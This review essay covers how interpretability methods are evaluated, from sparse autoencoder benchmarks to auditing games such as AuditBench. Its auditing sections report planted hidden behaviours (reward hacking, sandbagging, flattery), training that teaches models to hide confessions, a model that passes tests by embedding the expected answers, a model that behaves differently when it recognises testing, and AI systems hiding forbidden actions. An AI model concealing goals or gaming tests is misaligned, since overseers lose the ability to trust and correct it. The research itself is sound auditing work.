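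### Dictionaries with known contents

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from a known list. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs reached an explained variance of 0.71. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite an explained variance of about 0.67. Evidently, an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding most of the features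 that produced them. However, TopK's advantage disappeared on a real language model, where its random controls were as competitive as those of the other designs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a larger and more realistic test that other teams can reuse. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Each artificial activation is

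a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (usually zero) and b is a constant. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more concepts than any SAE has latents.

One score matches latents to features and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. Another, F1, measures whether a latent is active exactly when its feature is, with 1 as a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores despite poor reconstruction, but their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression trained on labelled examples reached 0.974. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same kind of gap on real models. Here it appears even though every concept is a direction by construction, so SAE failures on real models can't all be due to concepts that are not directions.

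Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed activations better but recovered the features less well. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations. On this design, explained variance would have misled a researcher who used it to judge feature recovery.

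Testing on data whose features are all known has not settled which design is best, though. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, with their own training settings and a slightly different recovery score. When each design used about 20 latents per input, TopK scored highest at 0.64 and Matryoshka lowest at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which both beat it in Korznikov and colleagues' test. The differences in training settings or scoring may explain the conflict.

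### An audit of SAEBench

Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, published his audit of it in May 2026. He examined five of its original metrics and a later addition, the 113-task probing suite. He left out the absorption metric, which he helped develop, because it detects one specific fault and does not measure overall quality.

He began by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.93 × s before one can be 95% confident that the difference is real.

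| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 113-task probing, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL (its "disentangle" score) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another for the difference to be meaningful. On single-latent probing, the threshold for a meaningful difference is larger than the 0.03 gap between trained SAEs and controls in Korznikov and colleagues' headline result, so a single run of that metric could not have shown whether the gap was real.

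Chanin then followed four SAEs through training, assuming that a good metric should rise as an SAE learns. Most metrics did, but TPP fell in all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more latents, and SCR fell in two of the four even at its standard setting of 10. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the SAEs got worse with training.

For the last test, Chanin built versions of probing, SCR and TPP for SynthSAEBench and scored 35 SAEs whose true quality he could compute. Sparse probing scores followed true quality fairly well, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. At their standard settings, TPP's correlation was −0.03 and SCR's was 0.65, as good as some of the probing results. But SCR's correlation was −0.64 with 500 latents deleted. SCR also scored a perfect SAE, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using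 SCR and TPP.

This last test is somewhat circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had defended SynthSAEBench partly on the grounds that it reproduces results from SAEBench, such as Matryoshka's lead, and Chanin then used SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench's metrics. But the case against SCR and TPP doesn't depend on this test, since both metrics also gave problematic results during training on a real language model.

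The audit's most discouraging result concerns the small improvements that most new designs offer. Chanin took four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting and trained each one three times. He then split the variation in each score into a part due to the variant and a part due to chance. Only 7 of the 34 scores depended on the variant clearly enough to rule out chance, and another 12 showed weak signs of a difference. Four of the seven are in the core group, which mostly measures reconstruction. The other three are RAVEL's disentangle score and the scores for 113-task probing with one and with five latents.

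However, nobody knows whether the four variants really differed in quality. If they were equally good, a metric that failed to separate them was correct. Comparing the metrics with each other is more informative. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 across four very different SAEs and 0.08 across the four similar ones. Even the metrics that clearly separated the variants disagreed, with the core scores consistently favoring one variant and 113-task probing with five latents favoring another.

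The most reliable metric other than reconstruction was 113-task probing. Its advantages are that it uses 113 datasets instead of five and a more careful procedure for fitting the classifiers. It grew out of Kantamneni and colleagues' criticism of SAEs.

### What is left for the benchmarks to do?

The evidence suggests that SAEBench is still somewhat useful. It can distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one, and its metrics broadly agree when SAEs are very different. Even if bad SAEs can pass a test, the test is useful for rejecting those that fail. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends keeping the individual measurements, with their uncertainty, without treating the overall ranking as validated. By that standard, Matryoshka's lead has less support than before. SCR and TPP no longer count in its favour, but it still does well on absorption, which the audit did not test,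 and on a disentanglement score that passed the audit.

Defenders of SAEs can also object to the comparisons with simple supervised methods. Logistic regression and the difference of means need someone to name a concept and collect examples of it. An SAE needs neither, so it could find a concept nobody had thought to look for. Probing, AxBench and MIB all start from a concept researchers already have, which favors supervised methods. If SAEs are mainly tools for discovery, doing worse in these comparisons matters less.

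But SAEBench hardly tests the specific requirements of discovery. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. A researcher can still check each discovery separately, but which discoveries appear depends heavily on the starting point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAEs with similar benchmark behaviour need not have reproducible features. In one comparison, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657 on RAVEL and one trained on 500 million scored 0.641. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that latents in TopK SAEs, especially rare ones, can stop activating when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. A researcher using such a latent to search for a concept would miss it in the reworded text.

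In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) object to the usual practice of giving every latent equal weight. A few latents account for much of an SAE's activity, so a random sample consists mostly of latents that contribute little. They sampled 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs and sorted them by share of activity. They gave a language model a description of each latent and three texts, and asked it to order the texts by how active the latent was on them. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most active quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest.

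That gap is small, and Gated and JumpReLU SAEs did not show it. The result on duplicates is stronger. The most active quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many near-copies per latent as the average, so a researcher who traces a model's answer to one of them may be looking at only a fragment of a concept that the SAE has split across several latents. SAEBench's autointerp score could not have revealed either pattern, because it averages over randomly chosen latents.

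Researchers have responded to the audit unevenly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) reports results on 113-task probing and RAVEL over five training runs, much as Chanin would want. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026) relies on SCR and TPP and calls them, together with the core and absorption metrics, "jointly sufficient" to catch every way an SAE can fail when the model is pruned. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) introduces another SAE design and judges it mainly by reconstruction, sparsity and a distortion measure that the design is trained to reduce.

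## Can success at practical tasks decide between methods?

Reconstruction error, like the deletion scores for saliency maps, is a proxy metric. The alternative is to compare how well people do a task with and without an interpretability method, using a task whose outcome anyone can check, such as finding a fault in a model. Researchers who disagree about what makes an explanation faithful can still agree on whether someone found the fault.

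Such a test can also compare white-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activations, with black-box tools, which work only with inputs and outputs. Proxy metrics can't provide this comparison. If plain questioning reveals a fault as often as a white-box tool does, the white-box tool is unnecessary for that job. Researchers usually plant the fault themselves so that they know what the tools should find.

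### Hidden triggers in image classifiers

In the planted-trigger test of saliency maps, the user already had images that contained the trigger. In another part of the same study, Casper and colleagues removed this advantage by testing feature synthesis tools, which generate images designed to produce a chosen output from the network. If a network has learned to call any picture containing a fork a "cicada", a good tool run on "cicada" should generate something like a fork.

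Four of the network's twelve triggers were small pasted pictures, four were everyday objects such as a fork, and four were visual styles. For example, the network classified a photograph redrawn with the texture of elephant skin as "ice cream". The team showed people ten images per trigger from one of nine synthesis methods and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. One hundred people judged each method, and another hundred saw the images from all nine.

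The best single method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method worked for the style triggers. Casper had helped invent the three best-performing methods, two of them for this study, so inventors had again done well on their own test. But other researchers could now try to beat the score using the same triggers and questions.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of two challenges. The first was to beat a 49% success rate, and Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of one of the 2023 methods. The second was to name four secret triggers by any means. Two of the five entries named all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two named three, and one named only the spoon.

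Both perfect entries relied partly on comparing the network with a normal one that had no triggers. A developer looking for an accidental fault usually has no such normal network. Guessing was also the only baseline in the survey. Someone might have found the object triggers without an interpretability tool, by running the network on labelled photographs of a few hundred everyday things.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

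For language models, the equivalent exercise is an auditing game. One group trains a hidden goal or habit into a model, and people who don't know what it is try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, some models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Questioning was not enough to identify them, and simple methods that read the models' internals did not do so reliably either.

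Results from four teams can't show whether the tools or the people explain the differences in performance, and no one can repeat the exercise after learning the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each attempt without knowing the answer, but the study used the same single model as Marks and colleagues.

AuditBench has 56 models, all trained from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. To plant a behaviour, the team trained a model either on a mix of 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it.

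Many of these models admitted to the planted behaviour when asked. The team therefore had another language model rewrite these confessions to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half of the models, the training also penalised the original confessions, which made the behaviour harder to uncover. Each behaviour was planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, which gave four models per behaviour.

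The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it also has one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens of text, it makes ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups and investigated every target model 16 times in each set-up, for a total of nearly 12,000 investigations.

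### Did looking inside the model help?

The table shows the share of investigations that succeeded in each set-up for which the paper states an overall result. In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text to continue instead of a conversation. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. A "helper" is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool.

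| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | white-box | 22.3% |

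Honesty steering is meant to make the model's answers more honest by adding a direction to its activations. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. The other four white-box tools were SAEs, steering towards confession, the logit lens (which turns activations from a middle layer into a provisional prediction) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words).

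The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the team had trained the target. The tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had not been penalised for confessing. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and they lowered success by three to four points on models penalised for confessing, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out. The four white-box tools other than honesty steering were about three points better than plain chat, while the three best black-box tools were at least 16 points better.

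SAEs did help with one model, which had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations using plain chat and in 8 of 16 using SAEs, which showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. But activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. This model was also one of the 12 the team had used while developing its tools.

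Black-box tools did best in this comparison, but part of their lead may come from how the team planted the behaviours. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations in the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate across all four equally sized groups was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% for models trained on conversations. Continuing raw text is a natural way to make a model reproduce the kind of document it was trained on.

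The scores also depend on the agent. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the agents never used it, and it became the best tool only when a helper was added. Another model wrote programs that passed tests by containing the expected answers. SAEs showed latents for competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence, so AuditBench ranks the tools by how well one small model uses them, not by how much information they provide.

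### When questioning is not enough

White-box tools should matter most when a model doesn't tell the truth about itself. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) tests them on models that explain their behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. It compares each white-box method with a black-box method given the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. Without this control, a white-box tool can look useful just because it led to better questions.

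Black-box prompting matched or outperformed every white-box method when the models explained themselves truthfully, but gradient-based attribution did notably well when the explanations were missing or false. Methods that many researchers had stopped using may therefore still be useful for auditing, although the old saliency benchmarks never included this task.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result for white-box tools. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. On an automated test that required a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could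 succeed even without access to the model's training data.

The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a fluent description could still be false. The auditing result is better evidence than examples of convincing descriptions because the investigators knew which behaviour the agent had to find. But the inventors ran the test themselves, on one misaligned model, compared with AuditBench's 56.

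### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit. They cite Minder and colleagues, who showed that narrow training like this changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might not leave such a concentrated trace, so white-box tools could do worse on natural faults than on planted ones. Text completion could also do worse, because no set of documents would describe the fault.

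A planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model. The screened models appear to have been the smaller Qwen versions that Sheshadri and colleagues also released. Their main results used Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained Llama did. Still, without such screening, a benchmark could count an auditor as wrong for correctly reporting that it found nothing.

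*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also doubts that an advantage in auditing games will carry over to natural behaviour. It still compares agents with and without a tool, but they predict a model's behaviour instead of looking for a planted fault. Researchers can check the predictions by changing the input and running the model, so they don't need to plant a fault to know the right answer. However, an agent could predict well from general knowledge of language models, so the comparison with an agent that has no tool is essential.

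### Google DeepMind's test of SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already invested heavily in SAEs when it tested them on a practical task, detecting users' harmful intent (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., March 2025). The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses every number in an activation.

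They trained classifiers on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's safety training. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text but with a harmless request, such as counting its words. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

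The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the raw activations. It scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A single SAE latent did much worse, even on the training data. Combinations of about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

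The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than a probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The linear probe outperformed the SAE method despite being simpler and taking less compute. Because the probe is also a white-box method, this result is not evidence against looking inside models.

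SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. A latent for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such differences probably also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could detect such problems about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong enough rival method.

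Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but did not think these alone justified a change of direction. They decided to give SAE research lower priority because other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods. They still thought SAEs were useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and did not abandon them.

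Waiting for several results was sensible, because results on one task may not predict results on another. Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should do best on their own task, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. A single failure could therefore be due to the task, but that explanation is less plausible when SAEs fail at probing, steering and unlearning.

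### Two leading teams changed their priorities

In December 2025, the DeepMind team described its broader shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommended choosing a safety problem, finding a "proxy task" that represents it in current models, and trying the simplest methods first. Unlike a proxy metric, a proxy task has a practical outcome, such as uncovering a hidden goal.

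The team used its own SAE research as a cautionary example. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but nobody could say what researchers would be able to do with a somewhat smaller reconstruction error. The team concluded that it would have learned faster by working on practical tasks.

Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs, which researchers had worked on for years, did not improve on it.

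Google DeepMind acknowledges that researchers can also focus too narrowly on a proxy task. A lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test but miss a model that deceives without stating its intent. The team proposes to keep testing whether success on the task still reflects progress on the real problem, but this requires the kind of judgement that benchmarks were meant to reduce the need for.

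Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. By December 2026 it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing models at different levels of detail.

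Lindsey's main reasons come from the current needs of safety work. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read their outputs may miss more. Some AI systems have also attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving workable. Anthropic already bases monitors on such translations but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

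Comparative evidence clearly contributed to DeepMind's decision about SAEs, while the reasons Lindsey gives here rest on need and the team's experience, not on a comparison of methods. Those reasons also complicate the lesson of AuditBench, because black-box tools may be the best choice for today's models and still become less useful as models' reasoning becomes less visible.

### Can research matter before it is useful?

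Some researchers would object that practical tests are unfair to young sciences. Convolutional networks, for example, would probably have lost a practical contest held ten years before their ImageNet win in 2012. A team that dropped every method as soon as a simpler one beat it would lose ideas that needed more time, data or computing power.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate orientations with different goals and trade-offs. DeepMind's team describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not call for an end to ambitious work, but it wants researchers to judge reverse-engineering by what it lets them do, not by reconstruction error.

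The team's best answer to the objection is that a test need not be immediately useful. If a researcher claims that one direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses requests, they can predict that removing the direction will stop the refusals. Leavitt and Morcos asked for this kind of falsifiable claim, and testing it requires no product or safety tool.

The team also recommends limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for such a test. That may be reasonable for a single project, but convolutional networks took far longer to prove useful, and a field that followed the rule strictly could abandon a promising method too early.

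## Do the venues and incentives of mechanistic interpretability reward comparison?

A team inside a large laboratory can compare methods for its own use, as Google DeepMind's did with SAEs. Most other researchers have more reason to compare methods if someone will publish, fund or credit the work. Attribution researchers depended on conferences whose reviewers valued novelty. Mechanistic interpretability developed largely outside those conferences, so its researchers had a chance to form different habits.

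### A journal, a web series and the forums

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the field's name to Chris Olah, who coined it to distinguish circuit research from saliency methods, which many researchers were losing faith in at the time. The name first appeared publicly in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers, published from March 2020 to April 2021 in Distill, an online journal known for interactive diagrams. Distill gave $10,000 prizes for outstanding explanations of research. In *Distill Update 2018*, its editors wrote that its main service was to legitimise research that did not fit the traditional paper. They also wrote that editors and authors often knew each other socially because the field was small, so the journal frequently had to bring in independent editors.

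Distill stopped publishing in July 2021. The editors explained in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) that they were no longer sure a journal was better than encouraging people to publish their own work, and that Distill's volunteers were burning out. The planned one-year break became indefinite.

Self-publishing did take over. Several of the researchers had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where they continued the series on the company's website as the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. A laboratory can make its web series as long and detailed as it likes, but no outside reviewer can require a missing comparison before an article is published. Such a series can also steer the whole field. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven works from 2024 that followed Anthropic's promising SAE results of 2023.

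Until mid-2023, most other researchers in the field shared their findings on blogs, in Discord and Slack groups, at invitation-only workshops, or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Some of those people advised against academic publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous systems.

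Comparisons are easier to publish on forums, where a post does not have to look novel to a reviewer. Two of the critical results that *The BlackboxNLP 2026 Reproducibility Challenge* cites as valuable first appeared on LessWrong. One concerns errors in SAE reconstructions, and the other reports that activation oracles are hard to use. But someone who reads only conference papers may miss such posts and never learn that a method failed.

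### What do the workshops and conferences ask for?

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, held in July 2024 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 93 papers (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024). Its call for papers invited evaluations of existing techniques, benchmarks and rigorous negative results, as well as cases in which mechanistic methods beat strong alternatives in a "fair fight". But reviewers were to judge submissions on originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance, much as conference reviewers had done in the attribution years. They do not seem to have read "novelty" narrowly, since three of the five prize-winning papers, judging by their titles, dealt with the testing or limits of existing methods, including one on how to test claims about circuits and one on measuring the progress of SAEs.

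The organisers went further for the next workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), they welcomed replications and critiques, said that reviewers would assess reproducibility, and warned that papers that downplayed or omitted significant limitations would not be accepted. More than 600 people attended, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third workshop at ICML 2026.

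All this gives comparison papers an audience but little formal credit. The 2024 and 2026 workshops were non-archival, so accepted papers do not enter official proceedings and researchers can publish them elsewhere. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited papers that the main conference had already accepted. Researchers who need a comparison to count as a publication still have to get it accepted by a conference or journal.

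Reviewers now have somewhat more reason to value careful work. ICML considers reproducibility and code availability when deciding which papers to accept. Its separate track for position papers has also given critics a prominent outlet. Papers arguing that "everyone should use my new and better learning algorithm" are directed to the main track instead. But a paper can be reproducible without comparing its method to any rival, and position papers can call for such comparisons without making them.

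### Who pays for the research?

Technology companies funded some attribution research too. Google employees, for example, developed integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Mechanistic interpretability has additional backers, who want it mainly as protection against dangerous AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good, have given millions of dollars in research grants. They name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Since 2021, a fellowship programme called MATS has been one of the main ways into the field for people from outside machine learning. At many elite universities, student societies discuss the subject over free meals.

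Safety funders can support work that a conference might consider too incremental. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for stricter standards in interpretability research, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded its first author. Safety funders also have a practical reason to want comparisons, since a method that only seems to detect dangerous models could be worse than no method.

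But funders can also reward researchers for adopting a label. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that grants and student interest led researchers in an older field to start calling their work "mechanistic". They also warn that some of the money could disappear if people concerned about AI risk stop believing in the approach. That risk gives researchers a reason to produce results that look promising, though it may equally be a reason to find out early what works. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

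### What did the newcomers rediscover?

The older field began around 2016, when researchers in natural language processing (NLP) started studying how language models represent grammar and meaning. They founded the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the ACL, the main NLP conference association, gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020. When the circuits researchers turned from images to language in 2021, many of them did not know this field existed. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often begin their history of work on language models in 2021 or 2022.

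Saphra and Wiegreffe give many examples of ideas with earlier versions:

- NLP researchers had used probes since 2016.
- Neel Nanda's popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.
- Several NLP papers had used sparse encodings before SAEs became popular, the first of them in 2018.
- Researchers had already found that single neurons could respond to several unrelated things, and had argued over whether studying neurons one at a time made sense.

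The most serious loss concerned controls. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers showed that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with stricter baselines and limits on probe complexity. In the same period, sanity checks for saliency maps revealed a similar problem with images. Yet SAEs had been popular for more than a year before Heap and colleagues tested them on random language models in 2025, a test that would have been obvious to anyone who had followed either debate.

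The split also meant that researchers could overlook the strongest alternatives to their own methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that one prominent paper on controlling language models left out about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Researchers can't compare their method with one they haven't heard of, and reviewers from the same circle may not have heard of it either.

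According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), defenders of the newer field replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Anthropic's work on "induction heads" gives this reply some support. Earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads did, while Anthropic explained how pairs of heads cooperate to continue a pattern such as ABABA with B. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from the older field, acknowledge that these discoveries excited NLP researchers and credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Their evidence of rediscovery is examples and public complaints, not a count, so it can't show how much of the newer research repeated older work.

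The communities have since moved closer together. Researchers from the older field speak at mechanistic interpretability workshops, and BlackboxNLP hosted the contest based on MIB. But BlackboxNLP (2025) accepted 28 full papers, while only four teams entered the contest.

### Testing explanations against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In the usual analysis, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond. A scan contains thousands of small regions, so some will pass a statistical test by chance unless researchers correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers are making similar mistakes and worse ones.

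The paper demonstrates the problem on BERT, a language model, with randomly set weights. The team ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, reduced each layer's activations to a set of components, and checked whether each component correlated with the reviewer's positive or negative opinion. Many correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. If a researcher tests 600 components unrelated to opinion, about 30 will pass by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.00008. The team expected their correlations to disappear under such a correction.

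A probe trained on the random model's activations also did better than guessing, because a random network's activations still depend on the words in the review. Correcting for many tests does not solve this problem. If a probe scores 70% on a trained model and 65% on random ones, it beats the 50% expected from guessing by 20 points, but training accounts for only five of them.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and count how often they do at least as well as the trained one. In the standard test, if 2 of 99 random copies match or beat the trained network, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. Researchers can also use partly trained networks, or randomise only some layers, to find where an effect comes from. Interpretability researchers can make such controls easily, an advantage over neuroscientists, who can't build a brain with the same anatomy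 and random connections.

Méloux and colleagues rightly call this a low bar. Like the 2018 sanity checks, it can be used to reject a finding but not to choose between two explanations that both pass. The deeper problem, in their view, is that several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well. Networks contain redundant pathways, like the backup heads in the circuit for "Mary and John", so two different circuits can each be enough to produce the same behaviour, and collecting more examples won't show which one is "the" explanation.

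They therefore want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors, then report the uncertainty. This would make comparison easier, because a benchmark must specify the same things, as MIB does for circuits. Researchers could also see when two methods answer different questions before ranking them.

### Three standards, and no method that meets them all

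Lee and colleagues, like Leavitt and Morcos, want researchers' claims to be falsifiable, but they also want them to be reproducible and predictive. A claim is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and under small changes, and predictive if it specifies what the model will do in new conditions.

They illustrate the difference with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that is active for every male doctor could represent "doctor" or "male". Both readings fit the data, but only the first means that the model infers gender from profession. To choose between them, a researcher has to predict whether the neuron will be active in a sentence about a female doctor, and then check.

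The paper rates four families of methods. One is concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that experts have named, such as features of an X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps | no | no | no |
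| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

These ratings are judgements based on the literature, not experimental results, and the table omits circuits. A "yes" may also mean less than it seems to, since a probe that finds sentiment in a BERT with random weights every time is perfectly reproducible but shows nothing about what the model learned. The standards are more useful for judging a single claim than for ranking methods.

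### A proposal for continuous review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case where peer review was not enough. Two reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, gave contradictory accounts of how a small network had learned group operations, a generalisation of ordinary addition. In 2025 a third paper concluded that each was partly right, and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare.

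One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed attempts, partial results and criticisms of published papers at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forum threads, Discord servers and private messages, where newcomers can't find it. Users would turn recurring lessons into short guidelines, such as always running a method on a random model. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and would alert everyone following a claim if one of its assumptions was refuted.

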